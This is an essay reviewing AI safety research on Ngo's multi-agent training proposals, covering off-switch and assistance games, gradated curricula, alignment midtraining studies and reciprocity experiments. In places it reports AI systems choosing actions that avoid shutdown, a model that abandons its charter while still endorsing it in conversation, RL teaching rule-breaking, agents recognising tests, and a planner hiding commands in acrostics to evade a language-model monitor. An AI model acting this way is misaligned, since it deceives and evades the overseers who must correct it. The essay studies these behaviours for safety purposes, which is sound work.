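Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs about the plan and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate how much the human values each outcome. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is still uncertain about those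 values.

The worker's ignorance of the task plays the same role in Ngo's design, making the planner's commands valuable, including a command to stop. However, the original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) removes that assumption, and its results make specialization look less dependable.

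In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run an old or a new version of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has a script that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Running a compatible script has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running a script for the new version on the old one crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5, while running a script for the old version on the new one fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1.

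If the assistant always asks before running the script, the user's best policy is to agree only when the computer has the new version, which earns the pair 1 on average. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs old scripts without asking and asks only about modern ones. Under this policy, the assistant sometimes bypasses the user even though it shares the user's goal, knows less about the computer, and is dealing with someone perfectly rational.

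Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the assistant less information or the user more can make the assistant defer less. This is compatible with Ngo's suggestion that a worker who can't see most of the environment has more reason to obey a planner who can, but a designer can't assume that each restriction on what the worker sees will make it more obedient.

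Communication also affects how much the assistant defers to the user. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, the user could make every decision. When the assistant and user can exchange only limited information, more communication can make the assistant defer less, although it never makes the pair worse off. This matters for Ngo's design because the planner and worker exchange only short messages.

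### Agents that infer a partner's goal

Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* lists assistance games and his own ideas about selecting for obedience as safety techniques that multi-agent training makes possible. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward, but at the start only the human knows what it depends on. The off-switch game is a very small example. Larger ones resemble the planner-worker design, except that the assistant usually has to infer the goal from the human's actions instead of receiving commands.

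Before Ngo wrote his post, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents in such a game in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. A principal and an assistant moved around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal knew which kind to collect. Both agents received a reward of 1 for each correct object and −1 for each wrong one, and an episode lasted ten steps. The agents had no separate channel for messages, so the assistant had to learn from what the principal did.

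In the basic version, trained pairs scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both agents knew the goal. When Woodward and colleagues subtracted 0.4 points from the pair's score each time the principal moved, the assistant did most of the collecting, earning 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, and could learn even from the principal staying still.

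In another version, each agent could see only one cell in every direction, and the assistant knew the goal in half of the episodes. When it didn't know, it moved into the principal's view, which worked as a question. The principal answered by stepping closer if the assistant should collect the object and staying put if it shouldn't, although nobody had programmed the agents to communicate this way.

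Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with people. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without one, in a version of the game that showed images of lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the original pairs of trained agents scored 4.6. In 12% of games, the assistant misread the person's goal and collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the human-assistant pairs did about as well as the pairs of trained agents, so the main difficulty was understanding what the person wanted.

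Woodward's assistants had to choose between only two goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The human player can see the plan of a house, but the assistant cannot. Both can place and break blocks, and they gain 1 point for every action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for every wrong one.

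A standard RL algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building to do more of the work itself. Ngo's shared reward avoids that particular incentive.

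AssistanceZero separates guessing the human's goal from deciding what to do. In a task where an assistant helps a human build a house, a neural network predicts which kind of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and find good ones. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

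Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

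These experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to infer a goal from a partner and that the skill can carry over to real people, but they are much weaker evidence about motives. In both, the assistant could earn reward only by serving the partner's goal and had little else to pursue. Woodward's assistants could collect only fruit, and Laidlaw's could only build. AssistanceZero's search also explicitly optimizes for the predicted shared reward, so the goal of helping is largely built into the algorithm.

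A better test of motives would offer the assistant something that had been useful in most of its training, such as a large stock of spare blocks. The partner could then signal the assistant to leave them alone. An assistant that understood the signal but took the blocks anyway would have the skill these experiments measured without the motive Ngo wanted.

### Private codes and artificial planners

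A problem that could affect Ngo's design also appeared in Woodward's experiments. In one version of the game, the two agents tended to begin every episode by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. This made an assistant from one run less compatible with a principal from another, and probably with people too. Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with a population of partners, as Ngo later did for workers and planners.

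A planner and worker that communicate in words have even more freedom to invent a code. "Stone" could come to mean "turn left", and the pair would earn just as much reward. The worker might then obey its planner perfectly but fail to understand a person. Training with many planners discourages codes that only one pair understands, but if all the agents learn together, they could all settle on the same code. To prevent this, the planners would have to come from separate training runs, or have some other reason to use words in their ordinary sense.

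A commenter on Ngo's post suggested sending every message to GPT-3 and penalizing the planner for anything the model didn't recognize as English. The commenter saw that this wouldn't be enough, because a planner could hide the real command in the first letters of the words in a sensible English sentence. Including some human planners would help more, since a worker that ignored the ordinary meaning of the humans' commands would lose reward.

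Even a worker that understands English might obey artificial planners but not people, much as agents in Ngo's earlier proposal might obey only avatars. Ngo shared this worry and added that people struggle to predict how an artificial agent's goals will generalize, because they tend to assume it will reason as they would.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a related problem when they compared eight computer models of the human player. They trained two of these models purely to earn reward, much as the planners in Ngo's simulation would learn. These two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants that trained with them did worst when paired with the full range of human models. The models that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of real players and, like real people, completed about 25% of a house in that time. The imitation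 data came from only five people, who played 18 recorded games between them.

Such a small amount of human data made artificial partners more realistic, which is encouraging. But this solves only the problem of understanding people, and a worker could understand a person perfectly and still obey only planners. Ngo proposed searching for failures in a wide variety of environments, with human participants in a small part of the training. He also wanted to test agents in new simulations with AIs they had never met. If some of them obeyed the others' commands, he would count that as evidence of safety, but developers would still need to test whether they obeyed people.

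## Training first in competition and later in safer settings

In another 2020 post in the *Shaping safer goals* series, Ngo suggested starting an agent in a competitive world, where he expected general intelligence to develop most easily, and then moving it step by step into safer settings. He called this a gradated curriculum. Nobody seems to have trained an AI system this way, and the language models that developers later built learn in roughly the reverse order.

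### From answering questions to competing

Ngo compared four settings in which most of an AI system's training might take place. He thought the safest was training a language model to answer questions correctly, because such a system has no experience of acting in the world and may not pursue goals at all. He considered it somewhat riskier to train an RL agent on limited tasks such as games, though its goals would probably be limited too. Long training on general tasks in a large simulation would teach broader skills but also reward large-scale goals. He thought competition with other agents was the most dangerous, because an agent could learn deception, manipulation or aggression and later use them on people.

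He claimed that the safer a setting is, the harder it is to build AGI in it. Many researchers at the time expected that a system would need to interact with a simulated world before it could answer difficult questions. An agent trained on games might never do well at anything else without a very sophisticated curriculum, and in a competitive world the agents' rivalry supplies that curriculum.

Ngo planned to train an agent in competition until it reached a given level of competence, then in a large simulation until it made significant progress, then on limited tasks, and finally on question answering. An agent that began by fighting over berries might go on to run a simulated farm alone, then solve puzzles, then answer questions about chemistry. Developers would have to change its inputs and outputs along the way, and perhaps its architecture. They could also add a pretrained language model.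 Ngo wanted the pressure toward large-scale goals to fall as the agent became more capable, but he didn't insist on these particular settings.

One commenter doubted that the last stage was particularly safe. Telling someone how to get to the bank requires a map and some way of searching for a route, and writing a good advertising slogan requires a model of human psychology and something like the ability to pursue profit. Training on human answers also might not limit a system to human ability. If people apply 10 units of problem-solving power to most subjects but only 2 to a subject they are unusually bad at, a model that learns to apply 10 units in general could outdo everyone in that subject.

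Another commenter accepted Ngo's ordering but thought the differences were too small to matter. The commenter used made-up numbers to describe the choice as one between a 99.6% and a 99.9% chance of disaster, and preferred to look for something radically different. Ngo replied that this depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. He was less persuaded by accounts of how a question-answering system would come to pursue long-term goals, and thought an AGI could be much more intelligent than humans but much less agentic. This argument applies better to a system that has only answered questions than to one that has already spent a long time competing for resources.

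### Whether safer settings are hard only at the start

The plan makes sense only if the safer settings are hard mainly for beginners. Ngo gave three reasons to think so, all based on intuition. One is that developers can make questions and limited tasks almost as difficult as they like, so a capable agent won't run out of challenges. Another is that an agent that has interacted with a world can connect words to the objects in it. Ngo said this reason relied especially on intuition, because he hadn't seen much justification for it in modern machine learning.

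His remaining reason was that capable agents explore better. Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. The more capable agent can learn from a much wider range of tasks, which makes it easier for people to design suitable tasks by hand.

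Ngo illustrated the idea with Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before the age of two but earned a degree in four years and wrote 12 books. He thought it would be much harder to train an AGI from scratch on the information Keller received, mostly through touch, than on what most people see and hear. Yet she did not learn many times more slowly than other people. In his view, this was because evolution had already "trained" the architecture of her brain, so she could learn from far less data. A commenter suggested that some of this training happened during her own life, before university.

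The analogy supports the claim about beginners, but it fits poorly with the rest of the plan. Evolution gave Keller human drives as well as a capacity to learn, and losing her sight and hearing did not remove them.

The machine learning researcher Oliver Sourbut noted in a 2021 essay on Ngo's series that people often make technological advances through structured study, after plenty of exploratory interaction with the world. This fits Ngo's order of training. But such advances also seem to need continued feedback from acting in the world, and an agent that only answers questions would get little such feedback.

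Text has since turned out to be a good place to start after all. Language models gain most of their general abilities by predicting text, without first training in a simulation, and developers then train them with RL on longer tasks. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on documents about how they should behave, then on demonstrations, and then in a diverse set of RL environments. Ngo had already noted in his post that language models were moving from limited tasks to larger ones, and he called his own proposal "a little counterintuitive" for this reason. He suggested testing whether pretraining in a simulated environment produces better language models, and it still might, but developers no longer need it as a first step.

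His point about exploration has held up better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that RL teaches a response much more easily when the model already has a fair chance of producing it. With a sufficiently dense and correct reward, RL could also teach behaviors that the model almost never produced at first. A model can get a head start from reading as well as from competition.

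### Whether competitive motives would survive

Ngo's plan also requires the agent to lose any dangerous motives it learned in competition, and he was very uncertain that it would. He had argued in *Multi-agent safety* that an agent's desire for resources would probably survive its retraining as a chief executive, whereas this plan needs such motives to fade. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the safer stages of a gradated curriculum could take up much of the agent's development, while the chief executive's retraining comes at the very end. However, Ngo did not rely only on the agent spending longer in safer training.

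Ngo proposed finding the part of the network responsible for goal-directed cognition and removing it before the next stage. The agent would then have to develop a new motivational system, in a setting that he hoped would encourage only limited goals. Fairly crude tools might be enough, because developers would need to know where the goals were but not what the agent was thinking. He compared this to the human brain, where he thought scientists could already identify the areas most responsible for motivation.

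This approach works only if an agent's goals can be separated from the knowledge worth keeping. An agent trained to find berries may have a map of the valley that records little except where berries grow. Later training could ruin the map while removing the interest in berries, or keep the map and much of the interest with it. Ngo suggested measuring how separable goals are from knowledge of the world in RL agents with various architectures.

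Sourbut reviewed reasons why evolution might produce separable parts. Organisms with such parts may adapt faster, and fewer connections between parts save energy and material. Artificial networks usually face no pressure to save energy or material this way, so developers can't assume that a network's goals will be as separable as an organism's parts. Ngo later raised the possibility of training an agent to misbehave in a limited way, so that the misbehavior would form a distinct part that developers could remove. Sourbut found this idea disconcerting but potentially useful.

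Ngo himself says that long training in a large simulation rewards large-scale goals. An agent that lost its desire for resources when it left the competitive world might therefore regain it on the farm, the next stage in his sequence.

Sourbut expected advances in AI to come increasingly from what he called curriculum engineering, the design of large and varied sequences of training tasks, and he wanted to know when an agent's motives become fixed during such training. He tentatively thought that whatever an agent learns early is harder to remove, because later abilities may depend on it and long training may spread it through the network. Training might instead gradually compress old lessons into something simple and easy to edit, but he doubted that this happens in large neural networks.

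He also thought that self-interested motives would come early in an evolution-like competition. He gave the example of an animal that can predict exactly how a predator will leap but has no inclination to move. Its prediction is useless without that inclination, so evolution tends to produce simple attractions and aversions before planning. If planning then develops around these drives, an agent could end up using its full intelligence to serve them. A designer might delay the drives by building a world where agents cannot tell what is good for them without careful reasoning or teamwork, though Sourbut thought such a world would be hard to specify. He concluded that a gradated curriculum cannot stop dangerous early motives from surviving until deployment unless designers have a way to prevent or remove them.

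### Early traits in language models

Language model developers train in the reverse order, so they want good traits from early training to last through later RL, where a model may earn reward by cheating. Evidence that early traits persist is therefore encouraging for them, but it counts against Ngo's plan, which relies on later training to change early traits.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of early training are harder to undo than those of later training. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further fine-tuning quickly erased what a model had learned from earlier fine-tuning, while behavior from pretraining was far more robust.

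In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how far this applies to a model's behavior. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI achieve many different goals, for example by letting it avoid being shut down.

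On the scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about good behavior reduced this to 9%, and documents about bad behavior raised it to 51%. All four models then received the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained with the documents about good behavior chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with the documents about bad behavior now chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training.

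In this experiment the good trait lasted and the bad one didn't, as Ngo would have wanted. But the later training never opposed the good trait, and the bad documents had initially made a difference of only six percentage points. Training a model on documents about an AI that seizes power is also very different from rewarding it for seizing power.

The timing results are evidence that early training matters less than Sourbut thought. Models that read the good documents only in the last 1% of their training on raw text chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after the later training, compared with 13.2% for models that had read them throughout. However, some models that read the bad documents only late stayed more misaligned. Sam and colleagues likewise found no simple advantage in introducing safety material as early as possible. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, and their two-choice questions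 measure what a model says an AI would do rather than what the model itself does over a long task.

### When later training disagrees

A motive is much easier to dislodge when later training contradicts it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns trading crews to voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that divides work among qualified crews regardless of cost. The researchers further trained a pretrained model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction-following training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

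When the charter and the price then pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases where the charter and the price disagreed and the correct answer was the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It also became more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as the charter's choice grew more expensive. In conversation, however, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Developers could be misled in the same way if they only asked an agent whether it still wanted to hoard resources.

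The task is fictional, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once. Still, the result suggests that Ngo's hope is reasonable when the training examples distinguish the existing motive from the one the designer wants. A few hundred such examples may be enough to change the motive, but thousands that fit both motives can leave it almost unchanged.

The safer stages of a gradated curriculum contain few situations in which a desire for power would change an agent's behavior. An agent that wants to control every berry patch in the valley can answer a chemistry question just as well as one that doesn't, so this training wouldn't push either to change. Question answering is safe partly because there is nothing to seize and nobody to deceive, but this also prevents it from penalizing a desire for power. It wouldn't reinforce that desire either, and a motive that goes unused for long enough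 might fade, but Baines and colleagues' 90% figure suggests that it could last for a while.

A designer could add situations that tempt the agent to hoard, then penalize it when it does. This would bring back some of the danger that the safer stages were meant to avoid, along with the problem of agents that recognize a test.

The charter documents had less effect when Baines and colleagues taught the assignments to a different model through RL instead of example answers. When the model could not reason first, the documents raised its use of the charter by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 in the training on example answers. When it could reason, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting phrases word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues also describe the wider evidence as mixed. A group at Anthropic found that the benefits of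 training on documents about a model's intended character could persist through RL. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, similar benefits tended to disappear as the models learned to reason.

RL can also reward the opposite of what a model learned earlier. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a written set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. The earlier training slowed the learning of one kind of misconduct but didn't prevent it, and the model often reasoned that its rules did not apply. This is a warning for developers who count on good character to survive badly designed rewards. It is also mildly encouraging for Ngo's plan, since an agent's competitive habits might be just as easy to train away if later stages rewarded the opposite.

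But those habits would come from RL, whereas the models in these experiments learned their early traits mostly from documents and examples. Traits learned through RL may be harder to change. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that beneficial traits trained with RL persisted under adversarial pressure. If harmful traits are equally persistent, the effects of a long period of competition could be difficult to undo.

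### Training in Ngo's order

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ran a much simpler experiment that did include Ngo's order. Small neural networks chose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct in 144 situations, and learned to predict which choice would earn a reward. One environment always rewarded completing the task. The other based rewards on human judgments, which never favored the task over the rule in 60 of the situations. The networks trained for 2,000 rounds in the task-only environment (about 14 per situation), then for 20,000 rounds in the human one (about 139 per situation).

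Networks that kept retraining on their whole history, a technique called replay, still broke the rule about 10% of the time at the end in the 60 situations where humans never approved. Networks that trained only on the newest observation were breaking it less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds of entering the human environment.

The 10% is roughly what simple counting would give. A learner that starts with one imaginary case on each side, then sees 14 cases that favor the task and 139 that favor the rule, puts the chance that the task will be rewarded at

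(14 + 1) / (14 + 139 + 2) ≈ 0.10.

The order of the cases doesn't change this sum. When Brennan and colleagues put the human environment first, the networks with replay again changed little. They broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 task-only rounds per situation, while the networks without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 rounds. Behavior depended mostly on the amount of each kind of experience in networks with replay, and on the most recent kind in networks without it. What the networks learned first had no special influence in either case.

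This suggests that developers following Ngo's plan should stop replaying competitive experience once the agent moves to safer settings. But the agent may then lose the skills that competition was supposed to teach, since replay helps preserve those too. The experiment also can't settle Sourbut's main worry, because its networks made one simple choice at a time and so had no later abilities that could come to depend on an early motive. A closer test would train agents to compete for resources and plan ahead, move them to puzzles or questions for a long time, and then return them to a world where hoarding is possible but no longer rewarded.

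## Teaching reciprocity through uncertain relationships

Ngo doubted that sharing rewards would be enough to stop agents from wanting resources. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, OpenAI researcher Bowen Baker (2020) had agents share rewards only during training. The degree of sharing changed at random from one episode to the next, and the agents had a noisy estimate of it. They still practiced reciprocity when he tested them in the original game, where each agent earned only its own reward.

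Baker called the method randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP). Unlike most of Ngo's proposals, it comes with a full set of experiments.

### Why selfish learners defect

The simplest of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Baker's version, each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other loses 2. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 2 and raises its partner's by 4.

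The game ended with probability 0.1 after each round, so it lasted 10 rounds on average, and each further round of waiting reduced the expected value of a reward to 0.9 of what it was. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 in every round, for an expected total of

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

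Constant defection earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent that alternates, starting with a defection, earns 4 and −2 by turns, for a total of

(4 − 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 11.6.

Even a completely selfish agent should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat.

Selfish learners rarely discover this when they train against each other. At first both agents choose roughly at random, so neither's next move depends on what the other just did, and defecting earns 2 more points per round. RL therefore makes both defect more often. Once they defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating just loses 2 points. Baker's selfish agents settled on mutual defection, as selfish learners had in earlier research.

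A more varied set of partners could prevent this. Baker imagined training an agent against tit-for-tat half the time and against a constant defector the other half. With his payoffs, constant cooperation would earn 20 from the first and −20 from the second, an average of 0, while constant defection would average 2. Tit-for-tat would earn 20 from the first and lose 2 only once to the second, an average of 9. The agent being trained would therefore learn to reciprocate. But selfish training doesn't produce tit-for-tat partners to learn from, and in more complicated games a designer may not know how to write one.

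### Sharing rewards without knowing how much

At the start of each RUSP training episode, the program divided the agents at random into teams, some with only one member. Each agent's reward was then a weighted average of what it and its teammates earned in the game, with random weights. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives weight *w* to its own earnings and 1 − *w* to its partner's. Cooperating costs it 2*w* and brings it 4(1 − *w*) through its partner, so cooperation is the better move in a single round when

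4(1 − *w*) > 2*w*, or *w* < 2/3.

At a weight of 0.6, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 from cooperating. At 0.8, defecting is worth 2.8. Evolutionary biologists make similar calculations to work out how closely related two animals must be for natural selection to favor one helping the other, and Ngo had suggested using this approach to analyze AI agents.

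In half of the two-player game's episodes, the agents are on separate teams and each is rewarded only for its own earnings. In the other half, Baker's method of drawing the weights puts *w* below two thirds 75% of the time. An agent therefore has an immediate reason to cooperate in about 38% of all episodes, and it regularly meets partners that cooperate for their own reasons.

The noise gives agents a reason to watch what those partners do. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of the weights and is told how noisy it is. The program sets the noise separately for each agent and each relationship, so one agent may know much more than another. Suppose Alice can't tell from her reading whether she gains when Bob does, but Bob's reading is clear. If Bob cooperates, they are probably on the same team and Alice should cooperate too, but if he defects, they probably aren't. Alice therefore does best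 by copying Bob, which is roughly tit-for-tat. Once some agents respond like this, even an agent that cares only about its own earnings gains by cooperating with them.

The original game, with no sharing and no noise, is one of the cases RUSP covers. The final test therefore removes the agents' shared interests but keeps them in a familiar environment, so it is a fairly mild test of generalization.

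### Reciprocity and reputation

RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other in the unmodified prisoner's dilemma, and did so faster when Baker allowed more noise in training. To check that they weren't cooperating with everyone, he paired them with one program that always cooperated and another that always defected. The agents defected more often against the defector. This reciprocity was less stable when agents trained with shared rewards but no noise, and it never appeared when teammates also shared reward almost equally.

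The noise had to differ between agents. When Baker gave all of them the same reading, they ended up defecting. When he gave them separate readings of equal quality, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a program that had exploited them throughout the game. Reciprocity was also much more stable when agents sometimes trained with earlier versions of the current policy. In most experiments, each agent in training had a 10% chance of being one of these earlier versions.

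Baker then looked for reputations, which let an agent respond to how others have treated third parties. He trained groups of three, with two agents at a time playing the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched a fixed program play another agent, and played the program only in the last round. RUSP agents usually treated the program as it had treated the other agent. Selfish agents and agents that had shared rewards without noise never learned to do this.

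In a harder test, Alice played a few rounds with Bob, watched Bob play an agent that always defected, and then played both of them. She should cooperate with Bob and defect against the other agent. But Bob may have defected in response to that agent, so Alice had to remember more than the last thing she saw. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60% more with the agent in Bob's position, though far from perfectly. Only agents trained with both noise and frequent appearances by older versions learned any form of reputation. Baker later reported, without giving data, that reputations emerged much more reliably if he also used negative weights, which make one agent gain when another loses.

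These tests don't show whether the agents cooperated only to get cooperation in return. The agents couldn't tell when a game would end, so defecting always risked retaliation. An agent that cooperated only to get something back would defect in a round it knew was the last, while one that valued cooperation for itself would not. The agents' restraint toward the program that always cooperated doesn't settle the question either, because that program behaves exactly like tit-for-tat until an agent defects against it.

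Baker also mentioned that agents generally did better when he told them their readings were very noisy, even though the readings were exact. Some of their cooperation therefore seems to have depended on doubt about whose interests they shared, much as the robot's deference depends on doubt in the off-switch game. An agent that became certain it shared no interests with anyone else might cooperate less than these experiments suggest.

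### Pairs and outsiders

The third set of experiments tested whether agents could form lasting teams. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. If Alice chooses Bob and he doesn't choose her, Alice loses 2 and Bob gains 1. An agent that sits out earns nothing from its own choice.

This creates a temptation to betray a partner. With five agents, at least one always has no partner. While Bob keeps choosing her, Alice can raise her reward in a round from 2 to 3 by pairing with Eve instead, because she earns 2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice. Selfish agents formed no teams and ended with a reward of about 0. RUSP agents formed pairs, most of which lasted the whole episode, and the pairs were more stable when training included more noise.

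Oasis was a much more complicated game, with three agents moving around a physical simulation. Each agent started with 20 health, lost 1 at every step, and recovered health when it ate, but there was only enough food for two agents. An attack took 5 health from its target. An agent earned 1 point for each step it was alive. An agent that died lost 100 points and was out of play for the next 100 steps.

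Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly across all three. RUSP agents died less often and earned more, largely by forming a coalition of two that kept the third away from the food. In the runs with the most noise, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode were of a single agent. Agents trained with shared rewards but no noise earned less and showed weaker signs of forming teams.

This is cooperation, but it harms the excluded agent. The shortage of food partly explains the result, since one agent had to go without, and a world with enough food might produce broader cooperation. Still, nothing in RUSP favors including everyone. Hubinger had worried that agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. Oasis is a simple example of how a group can become more cooperative while one member does worse, and the reward for forming a coalition would be the same if that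 member were human.

RUSP was also slow in Oasis, where a thousand rounds of training updates took about 3.8 million episodes. The agents still didn't learn to cooperate as well as agents that Baker had trained in permanent teams of two and one. Since better teamwork was possible in Oasis, he concluded that the RUSP agents had trouble learning it.

### The case against unconditional cooperation

Baker argued against training agents to always cooperate, even though it would be simpler, because people, and AI systems trained by careless or malicious developers, will sometimes defect. Agents that had met only cooperators would have no experience of defection, so nobody could guarantee how they would respond to it. He gave the example of an agent working with two people who want different things, which should plan for the possibility that one of them might not cooperate.

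Baker also saw a danger in letting agents decide when to defect. For example, if two agents are playing tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and their average reward falls from 2 to 1 per round. Another accident can leave them both defecting until the game ends.

A similar mistake with a person could be more serious. An agent that withholds cooperation from anyone who seems uncooperative could mistake an order to stop work for a defection. Ngo wanted agents to obey even when obeying left them worse off, but learning reciprocity may teach them to disobey in those cases.

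An alternative is to write the social preference into the reward permanently. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a preference for fairness from economics. With two players, an agent that earns *r* while the other earns *s* receives

*r* − *α* × max(*s* − *r*, 0) − *β* × max(*r* − *s*, 0).

The first penalty is a simple form of envy, and the second is a simple form of guilt. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points and leaves the other player 6 points behind, so the agent values it at 4 − 6*β*. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2, so the agent prefers it when *β* is above one third. The agent would still defect against a defector, because by cooperating it would lose 2 points and also incur the envy penalty.

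Hughes and colleagues used groups of five in two longer games and compared the agents' recent earnings instead of single rewards. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Groups solved this problem only when all five agents were guilty, with two of them doing much of the cleaning. The guilty agents were "quite exploitable". In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick an area bare. A single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those that picked too many, although the fines used up much of the group's reward.

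RUSP agents also learned to cooperate in both games, and their total rewards were competitive with those of earlier methods, though Baker made no direct comparison because the training algorithms differed. Random sharing worked just as well here when agents' readings were exact rather than noisy. Uncertainty therefore helped a great deal in some social dilemmas, especially when agents had to learn about reputations, but cooperation doesn't always require it.

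Baker said RUSP had "moderate success" and that he had tried it only with small groups. In larger groups, an agent has a much harder time working out which of the many actions around it led to its reward. He suggested adding agents gradually or slowly increasing how much reward they share.

### Cooperation with strangers

RUSP agents mostly met other RUSP agents and a few simple programs. Ngo's proposed test with unfamiliar AIs in new simulations would be more demanding. He wanted it to be the standard safety test for AI systems, preferably using AIs with very different training and behavior. Developers could follow it with increasingly complex tasks in the real world.

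Ngo considered many existing safety tests too simple for this purpose. A designer can label a square on a grid "off switch" and record whether an agent blocks it, but an agent that doesn't know what a switch is, or that anyone wants to use it, can't misbehave deliberately. To do so, it would need to understand other minds and predict the consequences of its actions. Ngo expected advanced language models to have the necessary concepts, but thought misbehavior would be easiest to observe in three-dimensional worlds.

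A year later, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) described something close to the first part of Ngo's test. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 80 test scenarios built from 21 games. Developers may train agents in a game for as long as they like, but the agents never train with the strangers they will meet in the test. Melting Pot therefore tests cooperation with new partners, but not in new environments. In some scenarios, a few strangers join a group of tested agents, and in others, one or more tested agents join a group of strangers. A third kind fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

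Leibo and colleagues trained three RL algorithms in two ways, rewarding each agent either for its own earnings or for the group's average earnings. In one game, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, agents walked around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before confronting each other. The scores below are average earnings per tested agent for one of the algorithms.

| Other players in the prisoner's dilemma | Trained on own earnings | Trained on group earnings |
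|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Copies of itself | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Seven strangers that nearly always cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Seven strangers that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Five familiar agents and two strangers that defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |

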